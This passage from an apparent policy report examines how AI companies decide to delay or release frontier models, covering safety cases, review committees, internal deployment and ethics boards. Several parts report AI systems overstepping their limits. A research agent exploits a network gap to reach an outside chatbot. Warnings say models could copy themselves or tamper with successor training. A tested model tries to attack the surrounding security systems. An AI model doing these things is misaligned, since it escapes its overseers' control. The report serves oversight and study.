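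Since April 2026, the LTBT has also been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic has needed the LTBT's approval for its choice of reviewers, so management can't choose a friendly reviewer on its own. But the reviewers can't stop a release, and they may finish after Anthropic has decided on it. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of sending them the report.

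An outside review can still expose a disagreement. In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. Readers learned this almost four months after July 15.

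### When Anthropic promises to delay

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, it must wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it must wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The policy allows but doesn't require Anthropic to pause when competitors are close behind and careless.

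*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better, on balance, than commitments a company would not keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The first point is fair, but the change makes it harder for anyone inside Anthropic to stop a release. They may now have to win an argument about what competitors will do next, instead of pointing to a rule the company was about to break.

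Anthropic has slowed down anyway. On November 10, it told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this on the models it expected to build, not on observations of current ones. Twenty days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay. Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

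Amodei calls Anthropic's actions voluntary in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). These actions are good evidence that a chief executive will sometimes choose to wait, but outsiders can't tell from them whether anyone at Anthropic could require him to.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Four other developers' 2025 frameworks describe release decisions in less detail: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. Companies often revise such documents, so the people or bodies that can delay or stop a model may have changed since.

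| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case, an evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough | A corporate governance body, such as the AGI Safety Council | The framework names nobody, so this falls to Google's normal management and board |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | The chief executive and the board, under the company's normal governance |
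| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from several fields as needed | A leadership team, which can approve the release, request more testing or require more safeguards | The framework names nobody, and Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and controlling shareholder |
| xAI | "Risk owners" assigned to particular dangers | The framework names no one who must approve a release | The framework names nobody, and Elon Musk controls the company |

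Google DeepMind has the strongest written rule of the four. Once a model reaches one of its critical capability levels, the company may make it generally available only after the governance body finds the safety case adequate, so silence from the body delays the release. But the body is made up of Google employees, and the framework lists several possible bodies without assigning the decision to one of them.

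Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches its highest risk level if it can't reduce the risk. At both companies, leaders decide whether these conditions are met. An outside director who disagreed would have to rely on the board's ordinary powers, which are weak at a company where one shareholder controls most of the votes.

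### One disagreement at six companies

Suppose a model with dangerous cyber capabilities is due for release on Monday. Reviewers have found a simple trick that gets past its safeguards in one attempt in 20, and fixing the problem will take four weeks. The chief executive thinks the company's monitoring will catch anyone who abuses the model, and wants to release it on schedule.

Suppose OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group finds a model's safeguards insufficient and recommends waiting, but the chief executive accepts the remaining risk and approves the launch. The Safety and Security Committee can still stop the release, but under the Preparedness Framework, rejected recommendations don't automatically go to the committee. If the committee doesn't learn of the disagreement until after the launch, it can only order a change to a model that customers already have.

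At Anthropic, the outcome depends first on the RSO. If he agrees with the reviewers, he can refuse his approval, and the chief executive must then persuade him, replace him or break the company's policy. If he agrees with the chief executive, the launch goes ahead. The board and the LTBT may learn about the dispute through a briefing or a later Risk Report. They have to approve the report only if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

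Google DeepMind's governance body can stop the launch by refusing to accept the safety case, but the reviewers would depend on its members to resist a senior executive in their own company. At Microsoft, the reviewers have to persuade the executive officers in charge of AI governance, who could block the release unless the chief executive overruled them. At Meta, the leadership team decides, and Zuckerberg can presumably settle any dispute within it.

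xAI's framework gives reviewers the least backing. A risk owner could object strongly to a launch, but the framework names no committee that must hear the objection and no one who can stop the launch by refusing approval.

A less catastrophic fault might not reach any of these decision-makers. If a companion chatbot's safeguards stopped working after two hours of conversation, the harm would probably fall outside all six frameworks. The company might review it under other rules, but these powers to delay or stop a model would not automatically apply. An impact committee like the one described earlier would need its own right to delay a release.

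### One accountable executive or a binding veto

One argument for letting a single executive approve releases is that nobody can later claim someone else made the decision. The executive also sees the whole company, including the drawbacks of waiting. A new model might help hospitals find flaws in their software before criminals do, or replace an older model with worse safeguards. In an emergency, one person can act within minutes, whereas a committee has to arrange a meeting first.

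The weakness of this argument is that people hold an executive accountable mostly after something has gone wrong. If an attack has killed thousands of people, dismissing the chief executive does nothing for the victims. The board may not even be able to dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors found in November 2023.

An executive and a committee might make different mistakes when deciding whether to delay a model. Suppose a four-week delay would cost the company $200 million, and shipping now creates a one-in-1,000 chance of $400 billion in harm. The expected harm is $400 million, so waiting would be better for society. But if the company can lose at most $100 billion, its expected loss from that harm is only $100 million, so an executive who considered only the shareholders would ship the model.

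If the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, the expected harm would fall to $40 million, and shipping would be the better choice for society too. A committee that bears none of the $200 million cost might still refuse, because its members would face blame for a disaster they had allowed, while few people would notice the benefits users lost.

Real committees don't have such precise numbers. If a committee is unsure whether the chance of disaster is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, it matters which mistake the company can undo. The company can end an unnecessary delay after four weeks, but it can't undo a successful attack on a power grid. This favors a binding veto for the most severe risks. It is a much weaker reason for a veto over every product, since many small delays add up.

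One company's delay may do little to reduce the danger if a careless rival doesn't wait too. Anthropic makes its promises conditional for this reason, and the argument has some merit. But a rival's recklessness doesn't make a company's own model safer, and every developer can make the same argument about the others. A committee that hears it should ask for evidence about a particular rival's model, as OpenAI's framework requires before the company can adjust its safeguards.

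A delay may also hurt a company less than executives fear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its pause. This is a single case, and investors may have been responding to something else in the announcement, but it suggests that investors do not always punish caution. Kolter's testimony also suggests that OpenAI could accept formal requests for delay without a public crisis.

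No study compares AI companies that have a binding veto with those that don't, so the choice rests mainly on these arguments. The best arrangement is probably to let the chief executive make ordinary release decisions and give a committee outside management a veto over models that pose severe, hard-to-reverse risks.

When reviewers object on those grounds, the release should wait for five working days while their objection goes straight to the committee. The committee could then hold the model for up to 30 days, but would have to state in writing what would satisfy it. It would have to vote again to extend the delay. The chief executive could still release an urgent security fix, but would have to tell the committee the same day.

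OpenAI already has a committee that can halt a release, so it would mainly need to send rejected SAG recommendations to that committee automatically. Anthropic would need a larger change, because the board's and the LTBT's approval rights now depend on the kind of argument management uses. It could extend those rights to any release that the RSO or the company's reviewers oppose because of a catastrophic risk.

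## Running a review before a model is released or used internally

In a release review, staff test the model and its safeguards, other people check that work for mistakes, and someone then decides whether customers or the company's own employees may use the model. The review should get the evidence to whoever decides early enough for them to consider it, because even a committee with a veto can approve a dangerous model if it receives the evidence the night before the launch or never.

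### What starts a review

A review should start automatically when a trigger in the committee's mandate occurs. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI makes an exception if an existing safeguards report covers the risk. If a model stayed below the High threshold, a smaller or fine-tuned version of it ordinarily needs no further safety measures.

Exceptions for minor new versions save reviewers from examining 30 nearly identical models a year. But someone has to decide whether a version is minor, and that person often works for the team that built it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) settles doubtful cases, but only if someone raises them. A company could list every model that staff decided not to submit, with a one-line reason for each, and let reviewers check a few at random.

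### What goes into the file

A full file contains three documents. The people who ran the tests usually write most of it, since they know which runs crashed and which results looked odd.

| Document | Question it should answer | Main contents | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities report | What is the most dangerous thing the model can do? | Test results, how staff obtained them, and reasons to doubt them | Testers stopped too early, so the model looks weaker than it is |
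| Safeguards report | What prevents that ability from causing severe harm? | Routes to harm, the safeguards on each route, evidence that they work, and the remaining risk | Nobody thought of one of the routes |
| Safety case | Why does the evidence show that the model is safe enough? | A main claim, the smaller claims it depends on, and the evidence for each | The writers began with the conclusion |

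OpenAI's capabilities reports start with automated tests. Staff decide in advance which score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold, so they can't change it after seeing the results. The SAG also considers whether the tests were sound, and it can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model. OpenAI treats each round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users later find better tools and techniques. A good capabilities report therefore includes what the testers tried and how long they spent, as well as the score.

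In a safeguards report, OpenAI separates harm by malicious users from harm that a misaligned model causes by itself. To address malicious users, the company might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests, that monitors catch abuse in time, or that only trusted people have access. To address a misaligned model, it might argue that the model can't carry out long tasks alone, reliably follows instructions, or can't reach the systems it could damage. The two sets of arguments need different evidence, because a model that refuses 99% of malicious users' requests might still break out of a test environment unprompted.

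A safety case connects the findings to a conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Suppose a company claims that criminals can't use its model to break into hospital networks. It argues that the model refuses nearly all such requests, that monitors stop the rest within an hour, and that any successful attack would take at least three hours. If a tester then completes an attack in 20 minutes, the argument fails, even though the figures for refusals and monitoring haven't changed. Reviewers could easily miss that failure if those figures and the attack time appeared in separate reports.

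*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies develop ways to produce and review safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and learns from the scores it receives.) OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI capability brings unprecedented complexity.

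In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, partly because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. An AI team that has spent six months on a model could easily make the same mistake.

### Who challenges the file

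The best remedy is to assign someone to argue against the safety case. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's September guidelines call for another team member to write a "dissent report" on each case. The dissenter looks for flaws and estimates the risk separately, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run.

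凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the leaders responsible for a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to care about the safety case's quality, although the same reviews may also include launch targets.

The dissent report is a good idea, and other companies could adopt it for releases as well as training runs. It would work best if the dissenter came from outside the training team's reporting line, had two weeks, and could see the raw results. An engineer who gets the file on Thursday and must criticize her own manager's work by Friday will probably find only minor problems. OpenAI describes the guidelines as early and expects to change them, so it is too soon to know how well they work.

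### Recording the decision and reopening it

After the challenge, someone has to write down what the company decided and why. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for going ahead with major deployments. A useful record includes the objections that the decision-maker rejected and identifies the exact model, for example with a digital fingerprint of its weights, so that nobody releases a later version under an old approval.

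Many approvals should come with conditions. A company might release a model only to vetted security firms, only for 60 days, or only while its monitors are working. Because a company can easily forget these conditions once it has approved a model, each one needs a named person to check it, and the approval should lapse if that person reports that it isn't met.

A company should review a model again when new evidence calls the original decision into question. OpenAI says it will review a model's safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, and will reassess its tests as techniques for drawing out a model's abilities improve. The September guidelines also require a plan, prepared in advance, to pause all affected training runs if something such as a new security flaw undermines a safety case. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should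 pause automatically, which is especially useful because it works even when no one is awake to respond.

It doesn't help, though, when someone acknowledges an alert but takes hours to stop the run. On September 20, eight days before OpenAI published the guidelines, a research agent found a gap in the company's network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, and blocked the gap in two independent ways.

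### When nobody starts the review

Even a careful review procedure helps only if models go through it. In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft shared a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before the public could use them. At least twice, people later disputed whether a model should have gone to the board first.

In the first dispute, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft at first denied that the tests used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that some had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Neither Kokotajlo's statement nor Microsoft's admission was sworn testimony.

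The second dispute was about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. According to a 2025 article by Keach Hagey in the *Wall Street Journal*, Sam Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model didn't need the board's review. When Murati asked the company's top lawyer, he said he hadn't told Altman that.

The dispute came up again at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His testimony is weak evidence about what happened, because Musk's lawyers had hired him at $1,500 an hour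 and asked him to assume the facts on which he gave his opinion.

The jury also heard part of a recorded deposition by Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman. She said the board had seriously doubted whether it could trust what he told it. Her testimony is sworn, first-hand evidence of the board's doubts, but it doesn't establish whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, and she had an interest in defending the dismissal.

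Both disputes could have ended quickly with better rules. If every exemption needed a signed note from the lawyer who granted it, Murati could have read the note instead of asking. The India tests suggest also defining a release as any use by people outside the company, however few. Users in a small trial are still talking to a model that nobody has reviewed, even if the company sincerely regards the trial as research.

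### Why a review before release comes too late

Employees often use a model for weeks before customers do. They may let it edit the company's code, read internal messages and run experiments, so a model that misbehaves could do a lot of damage before the release review begins.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that a model inside a company might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it tests models for a living and wants evaluators like itself to have the same access as employees. But *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute,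 also warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

OpenAI's 2025 framework only partly covered internal use. A model with High cyber capability needed safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, but the safeguards against misuse of a model with High biological capability were required only before outside release. Waiting until outside release made some sense when the main worry was that a terrorist would use a chatbot, but it makes less sense for a model that can attack computer networks by itself, because the company's own network is the easiest for it to reach.

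A review before internal use can't find everything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a few employees a model trained to work on long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. Internal use is therefore a risk that needs review, but also one of the best sources of evidence for the next review. It should start with a few people and limited access, and expand only when the results are good.

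annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a simpler rule. A company would file a model's fingerprint with an auditor and could then use the model only for safety testing until a fixed period had passed. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90, with an exception for emergencies. A fixed wait has one big advantage over a flexible review, which is that managers can't shorten it when a launch date moves forward. It also has an obvious flaw, because a team could spend the ten days doing very little. A minimum period would work better alongside a review than in place of one.

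### OpenAI's three stages

In November 2026, OpenAI described a process with separate stages for research, internal use and release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections | What OpenAI checks before the next stage |
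|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff train and test it in isolated environments with no live internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Whether the model behaves as intended, and whether monitors can detect it when it doesn't |
| Internal use | Employees use it for real work, with access to the internet, Slack and the company's source code | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring | Further safety tests, alerts from internal use, and outside testing of the most capable models |
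| Release | Customers use it for whatever they like, within the rules | Alignment, automatic filters and investigations of suspicious accounts | There is no later stage, but OpenAI investigates any failure of a safeguard, even a harmless one |

The protections change because the company knows more about a model at each stage. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it relies on keeping the model contained. Once employees need the model to work on real code, containment would make it useless, so the company has to rely more on the model's behavior. One of the tests before employees start using it this way replays records of past sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see how the new model tends to behave.

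The review before internal use is the biggest improvement because it requires a decision when a model first gains access to the company's systems. The rules for the governance bodies are looser. 日本時事新聞 reports that the SAG *may* check the decision at each stage, while the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the process. A company that wanted a firmer rule could require an SAG review whenever a model with High or Critical capability moves out of research.

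### How OpenAI cleared Astra

OpenAI was still rewriting its procedure when it had to apply it to the Astra model. On August 6, 2026, after several days of tests, staff concluded that they couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability. The next day, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training. The company told Axios that it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

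After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Larger runs for future versions of Astra stayed on hold longer while the company set stricter rules for their training environment. On September 1, it designated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and, in the same announcement, judged the safeguards good enough for release.

The evidence on Astra's capability was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so its staff built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in a browser engine. Astra still did far better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Human experts then watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of an operating system. Staff preparing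 a capabilities report should doubt impressive scores and check them another way, as OpenAI's staff did here.

The evidence on safeguards was good but less conclusive. When testers used tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in 12, so the argument depends heavily on the filters and account checks behind the model. OpenAI also set traps in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. A score of zero can't show whether Astra is much better behaved or recognized the traps.

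As conditions of the approval, OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with plans to extend them to more people doing defensive work, and added monitors that could stop a task if Astra seemed to be exceeding its permissions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the monitors could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI was right to accept that inconvenience for a model with these abilities.

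The review led OpenAI to pause valuable work, tighten its security and restrict what most customers could do. OpenAI later held back other models too, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But the clearance came only 25 days after the first public warning. OpenAI had said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but it released Astra without doing so. Its reviewers therefore had to apply a standard that the company was still developing under pressure to launch. The September 1 announcement also doesn't name the person or committee that cleared the model, so readers can't tell who would be accountable for a mistake.

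### Signs of a hollow review

A review can produce all the right documents without affecting any decision. A director who suspects this could look for the following signs:

- The company announces a launch date before the safeguards report exists.
- Staff change the pass mark after the results arrive, and the new mark happens to be one that the model meets.
- The safeguards report is last year's with a new model name. Reusing safeguards is often sensible, but someone should have tested them again on the new model.
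- The dissent report praises the safety case, or the team's reply to it doesn't mention its main objection.
- Nobody can describe a test result that would have stopped the release.
- The record contains a decision but no reasons, or conditions that nobody has checked since.
- Employees have already used the model for a month when the review of internal use begins.
- The company has never reopened a case, although its models and their users change every few weeks.

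### How many files a committee can read

Members also need enough time. Suppose a committee has four part-time members who each give it two eight-hour days a month, or 192 hours a year. If incidents, policies and other business take half of that, each member has 96 hours a year for release files.

Suppose also that each file is 200 pages long and a careful member reads 15 pages an hour. Reading it takes about 13 hours. Questions to staff take another three hours and meetings take four, so a proper review takes each member about 20 hours.

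| Files a year | Hours per member for each file | What a member can do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | Read everything, ask questions and check the answers |
| 12 | 8 | Attend the meetings and read 60 of the 200 pages |
| 24 | 4 | Attend the meetings without reading anything |
| 48 | 2 | Attend half of the meetings |

In a hypothetical example, a committee about the size of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which had four members when it became independent in 2024, can properly review four files a year. If it receives 24, its review becomes a formality, however clever and independent its members are. A company could quite easily reach 24 files with 12 models a year, if the committee reviews each model before internal use and again before release.

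The committee could divide the reading. If one member spent 20 hours on each file and the other three spent four hours each, a file would take 32 hours. The committee has 384 hours a year, so it could handle 12 files this way. To handle 24, it could read the files on the six most dangerous models this way and have every member spend two hours on each of the other 18. That would take 336 hours and leave 48 for reopened cases. But three members would depend heavily on the fourth, who might miss something.

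Paying members to work more days would help more. If each member worked four days a month instead of two, and other business still took 96 hours a year, each would have 288 hours a year for files instead of 96. With 24 files, that is 12 hours per file, enough to attend the meetings and read 120 pages.

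## Reviewing effects on users and communities

A release review covers how a model behaves in tests. Suppose a committee approves a companion chatbot in March, and by September some teenagers are talking to it for four hours a day and their parents are writing to the company. The committee could not have observed this before release. A body that reviews community impact therefore needs data from the product in use, contact with the people the product affects, and the power to reopen a decision the company has already made.

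### What testing the model can't show

Some harm doesn't appear in any single conversation. Suppose that over six months, 2% of teenagers who use a companion chatbot stop seeing their friends, compared with 1.5% of those who don't use it. If 5 million teenagers use it, the difference amounts to 25,000 of them. To have a good chance of detecting a difference this small, researchers would have to follow about 11,000 users and as many non-users. They would also have to work out whether the chatbot was the cause, since lonely teenagers may be more likely to choose one. The company could get better evidence by giving a new feature to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers, but it has to plan this before the launch, because once everyone has the feature there is no comparison group.

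Complaints arrive sooner than survey results, though they come mostly from people who know whom to write to. Outside groups can also find problems. In October 2026, the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, found failures in five areas and called the product an unacceptable risk, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). Three months earlier, *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (OpenAI, 2026) had listed the same group among the organizations OpenAI works with. Tests like these don't show how many teenagers have been harmed, but they are a good reason for a company to examine its own data.

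Reviewers also have to look for affected people who have never used the product, for instance through unions, schools, patient groups and charities.

People who agree on the evidence can still disagree about the product. Suppose a chatbot comforts 100 lonely adults for every one who becomes dependent on it. A statistician can estimate that ratio but can't say whether it is acceptable. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggest that an ethics board's jobs could include applying the company's principles to such questions. The board's answer is more credible if some of the people who bear the harm had a say in it.

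### From assessment to follow-up

Suppose a company wants its companion chatbot to remember everything a user has told it over the past year. A community impact review of this feature would have five steps.

Staff begin with an impact assessment that describes who will use the feature, who else it could affect, how it might hurt them and what evidence would reveal the harm. They also measure how people use the product now and specify in advance what change would reopen the decision, such as a 20% rise in the number of teenagers who use a chatbot for more than three hours a day. A company can't do this for every product, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to assess. Microsoft's rule is a good starting point. It requires a special review of any planned use of AI that could affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, injure them physically or psychologically, or threaten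 their human rights.

Consultation should happen while the company can still change its plans. For the memory feature, reviewers might talk to teenagers, parents, therapists and people who have stopped using the chatbot. They should pay these people for their time and ask them whether the company should build the feature at all. Companies often ask easier questions. While developing parental controls for ChatGPT, OpenAI asked outside experts which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress, according to its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The experts' answers usefully changed the tone of the messages, but OpenAI had already decided what kind of product it was making.

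The body then makes a recommendation that someone can check, such as "Turn off long-term memory for users under 18 until a six-month study shows no rise in dependence." From this, the product team would know what to do and what would end the restriction, which it couldn't learn from "Consider the needs of younger users." The body should publish its recommendation and the number of members who disagreed, leaving out trade secrets and private conversations.

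The company should have to respond publicly to each recommendation by a deadline, accepting or rejecting it with reasons. Meta has 60 days to reply to recommendations from its Oversight Board, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta commits additional $13M to keep Oversight Board running through 2028* (2026). That is reasonable for a policy on existing products, but it would let a company launch the memory feature on day 10 and give its reasons on day 60. When a recommendation concerns a launch, the company should have to respond before launching.

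Follow-up is the easiest step to skip because by then staff have moved on to another product. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes a case where the company followed up properly. On the board's advice, Meta began giving users more precise notices when it removed their posts after a government reported them as illegal. Over a year, the share of affected users who received a notice rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. These are Meta's own figures, and they measure whether it sent the notices, not whether the notices helped anyone. Most of the bodies below have no figures for follow-up.

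If the follow-up shows that harm has exceeded the level named in the assessment, the product team should have to justify keeping the feature. Otherwise the body would have to prove that the company should remove a feature millions of people already use, which is much harder.

### Two bodies that their companies closed

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, announced on March 26, 2019, lasted nine days. Its eight members, who included a philosopher, an economist and a former diplomat, were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions but gave them no power over its products.

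More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove one council member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Others objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, because Google staff had recently protested against the company's work on military drones. The economist Alessandro Acquisti resigned from the council. On April 4, Google said the council couldn't work as planned and dissolved it.

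Including people Google's employees disagreed with was defensible, because a council that affects the whole public should probably include some conservatives. But Google did not explain how it chose the members, and the council had no mandate that anyone could cite to defend it. The council never met, so the episode is almost no evidence of whether its advice would have been good.

DeepMind Health had a better arrangement. This part of DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, built an app called Streams to warn hospital staff about patients with acute kidney injury. In 2016 it appointed nine independent reviewers, including the editor of *The Lancet* and the former member of parliament Julian Huppert, who chaired the group. They were unpaid and signed no confidentiality agreements. DeepMind gave them about £50,000 a year, which they could spend on outside experts. They published a report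 every year.

The reviewers used this freedom to pay for an independent test of the company's security and, in their 2017 report, to criticize DeepMind for not involving patients and the public enough at the start. That July, Britain's data protection regulator had ruled that a London hospital trust broke the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams. In 2018 the reviewers pressed the company to explain its business model and its relationship with Google.

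That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google, and the panel ended. DeepMind said that a structure designed for a British organization probably wouldn't suit a global one. This may have been true, but the reviewers had just asked about the company's ties to Google, and they lost their role when those ties became closer. Although they could publish whatever they liked, they had no contract to keep the panel in place through a reorganization.

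### Unwelcome advice at Axon and OpenAI

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. Its members included law professors, technologists and people with policing experience, and the company paid for its work. In 2019 the board concluded that face recognition wasn't reliable enough to justify using it on body cameras. Axon agreed not to sell it for that purpose, which is one of the clearest cases of a company giving up a product on an ethics board's advice.

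In 2021, Axon asked the board about a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. The members discussed it for about a year and voted eight to four against it. In May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, although members had asked it to hold back, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings, a much more ambitious plan than the one the board had just rejected. Nine of the 12 members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project.

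Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, presented the announcement as the start of a public debate. After Uvalde, many people felt that any new idea deserved a hearing. But Axon already had a board for this kind of debate, and the company bypassed it after the members voted against the plan. Public criticism and the members' resignations halted the plan after the vote had failed to, but members can't use resignation as leverage a second time.

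Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council later in 2022. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. Axon called this early research rather than a product launch. The technology may well have improved since 2019, but a company that reopens a decision like this should ask its advisers first and publish their answer.

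OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on October 14, 2025, to advise on what healthy interactions with AI should look like. The council had eight members at launch, including specialists in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, according to *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* (Becker's Behavioral Health). OpenAI chose the members and says it remains responsible for its own decisions. By June 2026, the council's page listed six members and no longer included those from Stanford and Oxford.

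On the day OpenAI announced the council, Sam Altman said the company would let adults use ChatGPT for erotica. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the council's members unanimously opposed this "adult mode" when OpenAI briefed them on it in January 2026. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent and minors to get around the age checks, and one member warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach".

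The worry about minors was well founded. OpenAI's age detection system had classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so if that rate held for all of them, some 12 million could have reached the erotic content.

OpenAI kept working on the feature anyway, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. It postponed the launch several times and then indefinitely, while saying that adult mode was still coming. The council may have contributed to the delay, but in March OpenAI attributed it to wanting to work on things that mattered to more users.

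Adult mode is defensible, since adults can legally read erotica and may resent a company that treats them as children. The council also had more expertise in psychology than in civil liberties. OpenAI could have published the council's objections and explained why it disagreed. Instead, the public learned of them from a newspaper, and parents had no official account of the experts' views on a product their children might use.

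In July 2026, OpenAI still named the council among its advisers.

### OpenAI's other advisers

OpenAI has also sought outside advice on its legal structure, cybersecurity and mathematics. In April 2025 it named a commission to advise on its non-profit arm. Members included the labor leader Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a pediatrician and former head of a health foundation who later joined the wellbeing council. Fortune's *OpenAI taps high profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) noted that OpenAI then needed approval from California's attorney general for a plan to free its business from the non-profit's control, and suggested that the commission might help OpenAI's credibility.

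In July the commission concluded that OpenAI's technology was "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern and that the non-profit should stay in control, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight*. OpenAI had already announced in May that the non-profit would keep control. Pressure from the attorneys general probably influenced that decision more than the commission did. The commission had a single task and ended with its report.

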